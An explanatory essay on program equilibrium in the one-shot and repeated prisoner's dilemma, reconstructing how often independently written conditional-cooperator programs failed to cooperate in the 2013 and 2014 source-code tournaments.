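# How often independently written cooperative programs fail to cooperate: the evidence

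## What does it mean for two cooperative programs to fail to cooperate?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In the one-shot version they play a single round, so neither can reward or punish the other later. The payoffs below are from *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022). The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

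| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects scores 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does, but two players who both defect get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. The same holds for any payoffs in the same order (4 > 3 > 1 > 0 here), though real contests vary both the payoffs and the rules.

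### Programs that read each other

Now suppose that each player writes a computer program instead of picking a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs a move. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each noticed that this change makes cooperation possible even in a single round. Tennenholtz (2004) named the idea in *Program Equilibrium*. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which players choose programs. His program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

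If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts no longer match, so the remaining copy defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two always-defect programs are also in equilibrium with each other, just as two defecting players were in the original game. More importantly, an equilibrium describes a pair of programs already in place, but doesn't explain how two people who have never spoken would come to write that pair.

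### Three cooperation schemes

A conditional cooperator is a program written to cooperate with opponents that will cooperate with it and to defect against others. Its cooperation scheme is the test it uses to tell the two apart. Most of the theory concerns three such tests.

A program that follows Tennenholtz's rule cooperates only with programs whose code matches its own. The check takes little compute, and no opponent can exploit the program, because it cooperates only with programs that do the same. But this leaves it with very few partners. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, call the program CliqueBot and compare a population of such programs to "all-out war between incompatible cliques". They also note that Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his in the notation of recursion theory. The first two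 published cooperators of this kind would therefore have defected against each other. A programmer can add a list of other acceptable programs, but has to foresee each of them.

**Proving that the opponent cooperates.** This program searches for a formal proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two copies of the program cooperate with each other, provided that the limit on proof length is generous enough. Most people don't expect this, since each program needs a proof about the other before it moves, which looks circular. When Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, around 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect. The programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal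 system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". A proof of it would make both programs cooperate, so it meets the theorem's condition, and a proof exists for both to find. The proof depends on what the programs do, not on how they are written, so it works even if they are in different programming languages. The method may fail against opaque opponents. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, warn that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible.

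A mimic program runs its opponent with the mimic's own code as the input, and copies the resulting move. Two naive mimics never finish, because each simulation starts another. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates immediately with some small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent. When two of these programs meet, the chain of nested simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates immediately, and every level above copies that move. The expected number of nested simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 for ε = 0.05. A smaller ε makes the program cooperate less often with defectors but take longer to run, which is a problem in a contest with a time limit.

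### How both can defect

Caspar Oesterheld, who devised the ε repair, offered a neat example of failure when interviewed by Filan (2026) for *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Two people both decide on the copy-matching scheme and write it up separately:

```
Program A                        Program B

if opponent == my_source:        if opponent != my_source:
    cooperate                        defect
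else:                            else:
    defect                           cooperate
```

Program A compares the texts, finds that they differ, and defects. Program B does the same, so each author gets 1. Both programs would also defect if the texts differed by only one extra space. Neither program has a bug in the ordinary sense, because each does what its author intended. Each also cooperates with its own copy, which is the only test that an author working alone can easily run.

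The two programs differ in behaviour as well as in text, as Filan observed. When the opponent is program A, A cooperates and B defects. This happens because the copy-matching test makes each program's choice depend on how its own code is written.

### The mutual defection rate

The mutual defection rate is the share of pairs of conditional cooperators, among all pairs with two different authors, in which both programs defect. Conditional cooperators are programs whose authors aimed at cooperation with other cooperators. The pairs all come from one program pool, which is the set of programs that meet in one contest or simulation. If *m* authors have one qualifying program each, there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, so five authors yield ten. No published study seems to have set out to measure this rate, so most figures have to come from counting pairs in records kept for other purposes. Such a figure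 means little unless the number of pairs is given with it.

The count excludes programs that always cooperate, even though they may have been written with equally good intentions. A program that never defects cannot take part in a mutual defection, so including these programs would lower the rate for a reason unrelated to compatibility.

Two programs also fail to cooperate when one cooperates and the other defects, which gives the defector's author 4 and the cooperator's author 0. This one-sided defection can happen even when both programs were written with decent intentions. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. The proof-searching program described above instead defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that when these two programs meet, the first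 cooperates and the second defects, whatever limit on proof length they share. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program turns it into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. The second program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will too, so it must be the one that defects.

Crashes and timeouts should be counted separately where the records allow it, because writers on the subject treat them in incompatible ways. Oesterheld (2022) allows a program that never halts to count as defecting. Tennenholtz gives whoever submitted a faulty program a very bad payoff and everybody else a very good one. Cooper and colleagues leave the result undefined. Filan recalls entering a contest on Manifold, a prediction market site, that disqualified programs for running too long. Two naive mimics stuck in a loop therefore count as a mutual defection under one convention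 and as no result under another. If a contest's rules turned such failures into defections, any rate calculated from its results depends on that rule.

### Self-play and cross-play

A program is in self-play when it is paired with a copy of itself, and in cross-play when it is paired with a program by another author. The terms come from multi-agent reinforcement learning, where researchers train several agents to act together by trial and error. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to calculate the two scores. A square table lists the agents along both sides and shows the score of each pairing. The self-play score is the average along the diagonal, and the cross-play score is the average of the other cells. A large gap between them means that the agents depend on habits that agents they did not train with do not share.

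*IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) cites earlier work in which agents that won every game in self-play could drop to winning none with new teammates. A toy case in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) shows why. Two agents must pick the same card without communicating. Each learned in training to pick a particular card, which always works with a copy of itself but fails with an agent that learned to pick a different one.

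In a 2022 note on program games, Oesterheld compared five programs that cooperate conditionally: a copy-matcher, a mimic with a small chance ε of cooperating regardless of its opponent, and three programs that search for proofs. Each cooperates with a copy of itself. Of the ten pairs of different programs, six cooperate. The other four, which all include the copy-matcher, end in mutual defection, ignoring ε. Oesterheld does not report a rate, but his results give a mutual defection rate of 4 out of 10 between different programs.

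Cooperation in the six good pairs also depends on the programs' settings. Before cooperating, PrudentBot, one of the proof-searching programs, also requires proof that its opponent would defect against an always-defect program with at least some threshold probability. A mimic with ε = 0.05 defects against that program 95% of the time. If PrudentBot's author sets the threshold at 0.95, the pair cooperates. At 0.99, PrudentBot defects, the mimic nearly always copies it, and 5 of the 10 pairs fail instead of 4, although neither author would see any change in self-play.

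Some evidence points the other way. Wolski and colleagues tested whether agents do worse with unfamiliar partners when separate teams implement the same training method differently. To imitate separate teams, they built 22 implementations of Other-Play, a method meant to stop agents from settling on arbitrary conventions, and trained eight agents with each. They discarded eleven implementations whose agents did too badly in self-play. In the rest, agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from another, a difference well within the margin of error. So differences in code need not hurt cooperation when the shared method does not depend on them, which fits the contrast between proof search and copy-matching. The result is weaker evidence about the prisoner's dilemma, because the agents all shared a single reward and had nothing to gain by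 defecting. Their training method was also agreed beforehand, which may not be true of strangers writing programs for a contest.

### Who aimed to cooperate?

The failure rate depends on which authors we judge to have meant their programs to cooperate with other cooperators. Contest records seldom show this directly, so it helps to grade the evidence of intent.

1. The author said so, in a comment in the code, a write-up or a later discussion.
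2. The program cooperates with its own copy.
3. The program cooperates with at least one other conditional cooperator in the pool.

All three grades apply only to programs that also defect against an always-defect opponent, which keeps unconditional cooperators out.

An invented pool shows how much the choice matters. Ana submits Program A from above and Ben submits Program B. Cleo submits a mimic whose ε is small enough to ignore when the mimic meets a defector. Dov's program defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation, and Eva's cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. Proof limits are generous. Everyone except Ben left a comment saying they hoped for mutual cooperation. In the table, C means cooperate, D means defect, and the row program's move comes first.

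| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dov | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | CC | DD | DD | DD | DD |
| **Ben** | DD | CC | DD | DD | DD |
| **Cleo** | DD | DD | CC | CC | CC |
| **Dov** | DD | DD | CC | CC | DC |
| **Eva** | DD | DD | CC | CD | DD |

Eva's program defects against its own copy, which surprises most people because it looks more generous than Dov's. Critch and colleagues proved this with the same theorem that makes Dov's program cooperate with itself. Because a proof of mutual defection would cause mutual defection, the theorem implies that such a proof exists, and both copies find it. Against Cleo's mimic, no proof of defection exists because the mimic always has some chance of cooperating, so Eva's program cooperates and the mimic copies it.

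| Evidence of intent | Authors who qualify | Pairs | Both defect | One-sided | Mutual defection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author said so | Ana, Cleo, Dov, Eva | 6 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Cooperates with own copy | Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dov | 6 | 5 | 0 | 83% |
| Cooperates with another conditional cooperator | Cleo, Dov, Eva | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The same five programs and the same ten matches give 50%, 83% or 0%. (A different mix of schemes would move all three figures again.)

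The failure rate of zero deserves the most suspicion, because it counts only programs that have already cooperated with some other program, and cooperation is the outcome the rate is supposed to measure. Ana's and Ben's programs are excluded because they failed to cooperate with every other program, and those are the failures the rate should count. If a sixth author had submitted an exact copy of Ana's file, Ana's program would have qualified unchanged. A failure rate based on this grade will tend to be too low.

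Self-play is easier to check because anyone with the source code can run it, and the result does not depend on who else entered. But it admits Ben based only on his program's behaviour, and it excludes Eva, who had good intentions but designed her program badly. If some failures come from authors who misjudged their own programs, this grade leaves those failures out.

An author's own statement is the most direct of the three kinds of evidence, and the only one that concerns intent rather than behaviour, but it is also the scarcest. A comment in the code may be written to deceive. Filan remembers that many entrants in the Manifold contest had their programs search the opponent's code for strings that seemed to announce cooperation, which gave defectors a reason to include friendly comments. A statement made elsewhere after the contest, when the author had nothing left to win, is better evidence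 than anything in the file.

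## What happened in the first contest with visible source code?

In 2013 Alex Mennen, a member of the discussion site LessWrong, ran a one-shot prisoner's dilemma contest in which each program received its opponent's source code before choosing a move. As far as he knew, nobody had done this before. Mennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013) lists the scores, and in the comments many entrants explained what they had wanted their programs to do.

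### The rules

Each entrant sent in one function written in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. The function took the opponent's source code as its only input and had ten seconds to return C or D. Every program met every other program once, and none met a copy of itself. The 21 entries therefore played 210 matches, for a total of 420 moves.

The payoff matrix had a third row and column, "Other", for programs that crashed, timed out or output anything besides C or D. The row player's payoff comes first.

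| | Cooperate | Defect | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Other** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

A program that failed got the score it would have got by cooperating, while its opponent got the score it would have got against a defector. Failing was therefore always worse than defecting, and nobody earned extra points by making an opponent crash. But an entrant pointed out before the deadline that making a rival time out could still help you finish above it. If the rival was going to defect anyway, the timeout lowered its score by a point without changing yours. Finishing first mattered because only the top scorer won the prize of half a bitcoin (about $50 then). Mennen expected the effect to be small.

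Two other rules affected how programs could cooperate. Entrants could describe their programs to each other but could not copy each other's code, so they could not form a group of identical programs that recognized and cooperated with their copies. Programs also did not receive their own source code, so an author who wanted a program to simulate how the opponent would respond to it had to write a quine, a program that can reproduce its own text. Quines are fiddly to write in any language, and several readers said that Scheme had put them off entering.

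### The programs and their scores

The top three programs in the official run did not look at the opponent's code. Margaret Sy's program, which defected at random 80% of the time, won with 39 points. Two programs that in effect tossed a fair coin followed with 38 and 36.

A participant then reran the whole contest 100 times, which took about a day of computing, and posted the averages. The ranking changed a good deal. In the table, a dash marks a program that nobody in the thread described clearly.

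| Entrant | Program | Official score | Mean of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperates only with always-cooperate programs | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | Mimic with an extra check | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Random, defects 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | Mimic with a trap for other mimics | 34 | 34.37 |
| So8res | Long simulator | 33 | 32.93 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Random, defects 50% of the time | 36 | 32.48 |
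| rpglover64 | Random, defects 50% of the time | 38 | 32.03 |
| caa | Tests the opponent against simple programs | 32 | 31.06 |
| Billy | Mimic, to judge by its name | 27 | 29.62 |
| Devin Bayer | – | 30 | 28.75 |
| Watson Ladd | Tests the opponent against an always-cooperate program | 27 | 28.53 |
| itaibn | Random, in disguise | 34 | 28.42 |
| Alexei | – | 25 | 27.21 |
| nshepperd | Long simulator that often crashed | 25 | 26.55 |
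| HonoreDB | Mimic with a preliminary test | 23 | 26.43 |
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | 24 | 26.12 |
| oaz | Always cooperates | 26 | 26.10 |
| Sean Nolan | Always cooperates | 28 | 26.06 |
| LEmma | – | 25 | 25.14 |
| skepsci | – | 24 | 24.94 |
| SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot | Searches the opponent's text for certain words | 20 | 24.24 |

The field was simpler than most of the serious entrants had expected. Three entries were identical always-cooperate programs. Four were random players, counting itaibn's, which BloodyShrimp identified as a camouflaged random program. Only four entries (selbram's, BloodyShrimp's, nshepperd's and So8res's) were long programs that simulated the opponent under a timer, so that a slow simulation would not use up their ten seconds. Nobody submitted a plain always-defect program, which several readers regretted. One entrant submitted a program despite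 noticing before the deadline that it cooperated with a defector and defected against itself.

Under the table of payoffs, a program earns 2 points for every opponent that cooperates with it, plus 1 point for every match in which it defects. A program that crashes earns nothing for that match. The three always-cooperate programs in the official run never earned the extra point for defecting, so their scores of 24, 26 and 28 mean that 12, 13 and 14 of their 20 opponents cooperated with them.

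The official scores for the whole field add up to 617, which by the same arithmetic implies that programs cooperated in at least 197 of the 420 moves, or 47%. The true number is higher by one for each crash or timeout. Sixty of the cooperative moves came from the three programs that always cooperated. If every program had always cooperated, each would have scored 40 points, one more than the winner did.

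### How Quinn and selbram came out ahead

Quinn's program cooperated with the three always-cooperate programs and defected against the other 17 entries. Quinn gave up the chance to exploit the always-cooperate programs, the safest opponents to exploit, in order to get other programs to cooperate. The contest rules included a sample entry that cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate with an always-cooperate program, and Quinn guessed that others would use a similar test, as Watson Ladd's program seems to have done. Such a program runs Quinn's program against an always-cooperate program. Because Quinn's program cooperates in that test, the testing program cooperates in the real match, where Quinn's program defects.

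Quinn did not expect anyone to enter a program that always cooperates, and was irritated to find three. Quinn's program earned 3 fewer points by cooperating with them.

The program also slept for nine seconds before defecting. A rival that simulated it twice without a timer would exceed the ten-second limit and get 0 instead of 1. Quinn confirmed this purpose in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, explaining that anyone who ran the program twice would work out that it was hostile and defect, so Quinn would get 1 either way and "might as well lower their score by 1". HonoreDB's program did time out against it, because of the gap in the rules that the entrant had pointed out.

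Oesterheld, who later ran his own contest, discusses this kind of incentive in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. When a contest rewards rank, a player can benefit from another player's loss. He proposes splitting the entrants into two groups, having each program play only against the other group, and ranking it only within its own. He guesses that spite matters little in simple prisoner's dilemma contests because players can't hurt each other without losing much themselves. Quinn's nine-second sleep suggests that a time limit can make this possible, although the sleep probably didn't change much in this contest.

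Selbram's program defected in all 20 of its official matches, and other readers at first took it for a complicated always-defect program. Selbram then explained that it was a mimic with an extra check on whether the opponent could reproduce its own code properly. Selbram added the check so that the program would defect against always-cooperate programs, random players and anything else that did not meaningfully simulate its opponent. Selbram had expected many more mimics and much more mutual cooperation. The program came second in the reruns, and it did well because no opponent met its conditions for cooperating.

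Nobody submitted a program that always defects, but the scores can be used to work out how well one would have done. In the official run, selbram's program earned 34 points, 20 for its own defections and 14 from seven opponents that cooperated with it. A reader called hylleddin checked these seven and found that all except Sy's random program and HonoreDB's would also have cooperated with a program that simply returns D. Hylleddin concluded that selbram's program was a reasonable stand-in for an always-defect entry. If so, a one-line program that always defected would have come second or close to it in the reruns.

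### Did random play beat source analysis?

Mennen pointed out in the announcement that all three top scorers ignored the opponent's code. Some readers took this as evidence that reading code had failed, and one called it depressing. Another described the contest as a thinly disguised request for a robot that can understand programs, and inferred from the random winners that no entrant had any idea how to build one.

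One commenter made a theoretical version of this complaint, based on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can reliably decide, for every possible opponent, a question about what that opponent does (as opposed to how its text looks). The commenter took this to mean that analysis would tell you nothing interesting unless your opponent had written its program to be easy to analyse. But a contestant only needs a method that works on the other 20 programs, which the theorem doesn't rule out. Another commenter replied that always-cooperate and always-defect programs are easy to tell apart, since you can run either one once and look at the answer.

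The contestants had two other replies. The first was that a single run proves little when so many programs are random. In the official results, the scores of the three always-cooperate programs differed by as much as 4 points, even though the programs were identical, and only 3 points separated first place from third. Over 100 reruns, the always-cooperate programs scored within 0.06 points of each other.

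Luck raised Sy's winning score. Her program should defect in 16 of 20 matches on average, but in the official run it defected in 19, cooperating only with selbram's program. The chance of 19 or more defections is about 7%. Because an opponent cannot see the result of the random draw, each extra defection was worth exactly 1 point. The three extra defections therefore account for 3 of the 4 points by which her official score exceeded her average.

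BloodyShrimp suspected that people submitted random programs largely because of this variance. They had an incentive to do so because, as Oesterheld points out in his piece for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a contest that rewards only the top places makes a risky entry more attractive than its average score would justify.

But luck does not fully explain the results. Averaged over 100 reruns, Sy's program was still third and the two fair coins sixth and seventh, ahead of most programs that read their opponents. In the other reply, BloodyShrimp agreed that nobody had beaten the random players in the official run, but called that description misleading because the pool was small, inclined to defect and almost 20% random. Cleverer programs had little opportunity to gain an advantage in such a pool.

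The rerun averages allow a rough test of that explanation. The next table splits the scores of several programs into their two parts. Only the final column comes from the thread; the number of defections comes from the descriptions of the programs, and the number of cooperating opponents is calculated from the other two figures. The figures for selbram's program are based on the assumption that it still defected every time, as it had in the official run.

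| Program | Its own defections | Opponents that cooperated with it | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate (average of three) | 0 | 13.0 | 26.1 |
| Fair coin (average of two) | 10 | 11.1 | 32.3 |
| Margaret Sy | 16 | 9.5 | 34.95 |
| selbram | 20 | 8.1 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | 17 | 10.0 | 37.08 |

The opponents responded to the source code they read. An always-cooperate program got cooperation from 13 of them and an always-defect program from about 8, a difference of only 5. Compared with an always-cooperate program, selbram's program lost 10 points by having five fewer cooperators but gained 20 by defecting 20 times. Ten of the twenty opponents would have had to change their move in response to remove the advantage of defecting.

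Sniffnoy, who ran out of time to enter, had planned a program that used the same threshold. It would have estimated the probability that its choice affected the opponent's, and cooperated if that probability was at least one half. Across this pool the probability was closer to one quarter, so a program that knew nothing about its particular opponent would have done best to defect.

By the same accounting, Quinn's trick gained only about 1 point over selbram's program. About two more programs cooperated with Quinn's, which was worth 4 points, but it gave up 3 points by cooperating with the always-cooperate programs. Most of Quinn's score came from defecting, which the other programs seldom punished.

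Programs that played at random did well in 2013 because there were so few working mimics to outscore them, not because random play was especially effective against programs that simulate. When a mimic simulates a program that tosses a fair coin, it copies the result of one toss, but the program tosses again in the real match, so their moves are unrelated. Each cooperates half the time and averages 1.5 points, less than the 2 points each that two mimics get by cooperating with each other. In a field of twenty working mimics, the coin-tossing program would average 30 points in total, while each mimic would get almost 40.

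The random programs could also have done worse against prepared opponents. Several contestants said that if they had expected so many random entries, they would have simulated the opponent repeatedly and defected if its answers varied. One commenter predicted that random programs would be destroyed in a second contest for this reason. The same commenter thought that contestants who wrote complicated programs had concentrated on outwitting each other and neglected the simple opponents that made up much of the field. BloodyShrimp broadly agreed, but added that some of the apparent neglect was deliberate, because a program sometimes had to pass up easy points against a simple opponent in order to fool a complicated one, as Quinn's did.

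The random players finished in the top three by luck, and their respectable average scores were due to the mix of programs they faced, so the popular reading of the contest is wrong about them. It is closer to the truth about source analysis. The two programs that overtook Sy's read their opponents' source code, but neither used that information to reach mutual cooperation with another conditional cooperator.

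### How many cooperative pairs failed?

Mennen published a chart of every matchup, and the participant who reran the contest published the raw output. A complete count of pairs would require those records, but the scores and the authors' explanations are enough for a partial one.

Most of the entries do not qualify as conditionally cooperative. The always-cooperate programs cooperated unconditionally, and the random players did not respond to their opponents. Quinn's program was designed to deceive cooperators, and the word-searching program cooperated with a plain defector. Excluding these leaves at most twelve entries that could qualify.

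Three of the twelve authors explained after the contest, with nothing left to win, that they had written conditional cooperators:

- Selbram wrote the mimic with the extra check.
- Nshepperd's program was meant to cooperate if the opponent would cooperate in return. By nshepperd's account, it crashed whenever it simulated a program that itself ran other code.
- HonoreDB's program first simulated the opponent twice against a disguised always-defect program. If the opponent cooperated both times, it defected. Otherwise it acted as a mimic.

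The evidence about So8res and BloodyShrimp is more ambiguous. Before the deadline, So8res posted instructions for writing mimics that would cooperate with one another, and invited other entrants to join in. In this design, each nested simulation contains a copy of the mimic with a counter reduced by one, and the copy cooperates when the counter reaches zero. The invitation sounds cooperative, but So8res made it while still competing, and BloodyShrimp suspected a trap. BloodyShrimp expected many mimics to change length from one level of simulation to the next, and had written a program that defected if it saw such a change and otherwise behaved as a mimic. BloodyShrimp only partly fits the definition, having planned to cooperate with some cooperators and exploit others.

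If we count just the first three authors, there are three pairs. With So8res and BloodyShrimp there are ten.

The four pairs involving selbram's program are the easiest to reconstruct, because that program always defected. HonoreDB's program cooperated with it, so that match was a one-sided defection. According to hylleddin's check, the only other programs that cooperated with selbram's were Sy's and some that would have cooperated with any defector. Conditional cooperators don't belong to that last group, so the programs by So8res and BloodyShrimp must have defected too, provided that they qualify as conditional cooperators and returned an answer. Nshepperd's program would have crashed, because selbram's program simulates its opponents.

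Nshepperd's other three opponents also ran simulations, so its program should have crashed against each of them as well. Their moves against it are less clear. Neither the thread nor the scores show how the remaining three pairs, those among So8res, BloodyShrimp and HonoreDB, ended.

| Authors counted | Pairs | Both cooperated | One-sided defection | Both defected | At least one crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
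| selbram, nshepperd, HonoreDB | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The same, with So8res and BloodyShrimp | 10 | 0 to 3 | 1 to 4 | 2 to 5 | 4 |

None of these counts appears in *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results*; all of them are reconstructions of the official run. With crashes kept separate, the mutual defection rate is 0 out of 3 for the narrower group and between 2 and 5 out of 10 for the wider one. If a crash counts as a defection, the figures become 1 or 2 out of 3 and between 3 and 9 out of 10. (The ranges allow for timeouts only where an author reported them, so a few of the unresolved pairs could turn out to be failures of that kind instead.)

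The range for mutual defection is too wide to be much use as a rate, but the figure for cooperation is firmer. At most 3 of the 10 pairs cooperated, and none of the 3 pairs whose authors had most clearly aimed at cooperation did so. However, Selbram's strict check and nshepperd's crash together prevented cooperation in 7 of the 10 pairs, and the count could be quite different if either author had run a few more tests. The other 7 entries might also change it. If all of them were conditional cooperators, there would be 66 pairs to examine instead of 10.

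These entrants were also less isolated than the two authors in the copy-matching example. Mennen had encouraged them to discuss how to achieve mutual cooperation, and they did so for weeks before the deadline. They did not agree on a common scheme, but several settled on some form of mimic.

After reading the discussion, one entrant who submitted an always-cooperate program guessed that the other programs would cooperate with it but might fail to cooperate with each other. When the scores came in, the entrant called this hypothesis incorrect, which seems too harsh. Leaving aside the random players and the other two always-cooperate entries, about nine of the remaining fourteen programs cooperated with an always-cooperate program in a typical rerun, and most of the pairs that can be reconstructed failed to cooperate with each other. The entry scored badly because, in this pool, a program that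 defected against everyone gained more from defecting than it lost from the few partners that stopped cooperating with it.

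## Do repeated play and a built-in simulator help?

The 2013 programs played a single move against each opponent, and authors who wanted to simulate an opponent had to write their own simulator. Two later contests changed both conditions. In 2014 the LessWrong user tetronian2 ran a contest in which programs played each other for 100 rounds and could call a built-in simulator. In November 2023 Isaac King ran another on Manifold, for JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters.

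In 2014, at least 20 of 27 pairs of conditional cooperators cooperated for nearly the whole match, but in 2023 the field as a whole cooperated on only about 42% of moves, slightly less than in 2013.

### Why repetition should help

When two programs play each other repeatedly, each can respond to the other's past moves instead of having to predict its moves from its code. The best-known strategy for this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It was famous long before 2014 because, as the Cooperative AI Foundation notes, Robert Axelrod had identified it as a good strategy in two contests he ran. Two people who have never spoken can easily both think of tit-for-tat, and their programs will cooperate even if their code is very different.

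Everyone who entered in 2014 knew that round 100 was the last. Nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so each program does better by defecting there. If both will defect in round 100, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to round 1.

With a simulator, a program can look ahead and punish a planned defection before it happens. One entrant gave a simple example. (In this contest each program got 3 points for a round in which both cooperated and 1 for a round in which both defected. A lone defector got 5 and its victim got 0.) The example program works like this:

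- If either program has ever defected, defect.
- In round 98, simulate what the opponent will do in rounds 99 and 100. Defect if it will defect in either, or if the simulation times out.
- Otherwise, cooperate.

An opponent that defects in round 98 or earlier gains 2 points immediately, then loses at least 4 because it gets 1 point instead of 3 in each remaining round. An opponent that plans to defect in round 99 or 100 meets a defection in round 98, and gets at most 3 points from the last three rounds instead of 9. Either way, it would have done better to cooperate throughout. The simulations always end, because each one looks at a later round and the match has a last round.

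The entrant added that many different programs can follow this principle and still cooperate with each other, which copy-matching programs can't do.

### How the 2014 contest worked

Entrants submitted 11 programs, all written in Haskell. A program could simulate its opponent playing against some other program, with any history of earlier rounds, and see which move the opponent made. It could not read the opponent's source code. Each program had five seconds per round and could set a shorter limit on any simulation it ran.

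Without source code, nobody could write a copy-matcher, the scheme responsible for all four failures in Oesterheld's comparison of five programs. Before the deadline, one reader objected that the 2014 contest was no longer a program equilibrium game, and tetronian2 conceded that the reader was probably right. So the 2014 entrants had an easier task than the 2013 entrants for a reason unrelated to repetition.

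The simulator also had a fault. Before the deadline, a participant wrote a deliberately perverse test program that unexpectedly beat one of the sample mimics by 500 points to 0. Another participant traced this to nested simulations, each with its own time limit, where a timeout could stop the wrong simulation. The proposed fix still left some results dependent on timing.

In each tournament, every program played every other program once. The lower-scoring half then dropped out and the rest played again, until one program was left or the survivors tied. Usually the field shrank from 11 programs to 6 and then to 3. The organiser ran the whole tournament 1,000 times and ranked the programs by how often they came first.

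| Tournaments | Result |
|---|---|
| 963 | Three-way tie between CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot |
| 32 | TatForTit won alone |
| 5 | Two-way tie between CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot |

The three programs that usually tied used similar methods. Each simulated its opponent to find out whether the opponent would punish a defection, then cooperated if so and defected if not. In the final stage they cooperated with each other in all 100 rounds.

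The sample is effectively 11 programs, even though they played a thousand tournaments. Most of them made the same moves every time they met the same opponent, so each tournament mostly repeated the previous one and added little evidence.

TatForTit won by defecting just before the end. Against CheeseBot, it defected in round 98, both programs defected in the last two rounds, and TatForTit won 298–293. If TatForTit had cooperated throughout, each program would have scored 300, so defecting lowered its own score by 2 points and CheeseBot's by 7. This makes sense in a contest that eliminates the lower scorers, though not for a player trying only to maximize its own points. TatForTit survived the first stage in only 36 tournaments and won 32 of them.

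### How many pairs failed in 2014?

After the contest, tetronian2 ran each program against its own copy. Eight of the 11 cooperated in every round: CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot, SimHatingTitForTat, SimpleTFTseer, SwitchBot, TatForTit, TwoFacedTit and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot. DefectBot and Pip, a 500-line program, defected in every round. AnderBot cooperated with its copy until one of them defected at random, and then both defected for the rest of the match.

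These eight programs also defect against an always-defect opponent, so they qualify as conditional cooperators by the self-play test. They form 28 pairs, but one person wrote both SimpleTFTseer and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot. He had asked tetronian2 to replace the first with the second, and both went in by mistake. Without that pair, there are 27 pairs of programs by different authors.

In repeated play, a pair can cooperate in some rounds and not in others, so a pair counts as a failure here if both programs defected in most of the 100 rounds. The organiser published a log of every match. A full count would start from those logs, but the organiser's and entrants' accounts of them are enough to classify most of the pairs.

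Six of the eight (all but TatForTit and SimpleTFTseer) survived the first stage in nearly every tournament. These six form 15 pairs, and tetronian2 reported that the high-scoring programs almost always cooperated with each other, apart from an occasional defection near the end.

TatForTit failed to cooperate with VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot. Their match ended 104–99, so one program defected alone in one round and both defected in the other 99. TatForTit must have cooperated for most of the match with each of the other five. In the 32 tournaments that it won, it came in the top three of a six-program second stage. A long run of mutual defection with any one of those opponents would have lowered its score by about 200 points, too much for it to finish in the top three.

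SimpleTFTseer is the least certain case. It fell into lasting defection with DavidMonRoBot because it simulated the last round and predicted a defection. The organiser also listed SimpleTFTseer among the programs that high scorers tended to defect against, so some or all of its other five pairs may also have failed.

| Programs counted | Pairs | Mostly cooperated | Mostly defected | Mutual defection rate |
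|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 27 | 20 to 25 | 2 to 7 | 7% to 26% |
| Without SimpleTFTseer, which its author had withdrawn | 21 | 20 | 1 | 5% |

These counts are reconstructions, and tetronian2 gave no such rate. Even the top of the range is lower than most people would expect after 2013, when at most 3 of 10 pairs cooperated. But the 2013 group was selected by what authors said they intended, and the 2014 group by whether each program cooperated with a copy of itself. Pip failed that test, so it is missing from the 2014 count regardless of what its author intended.

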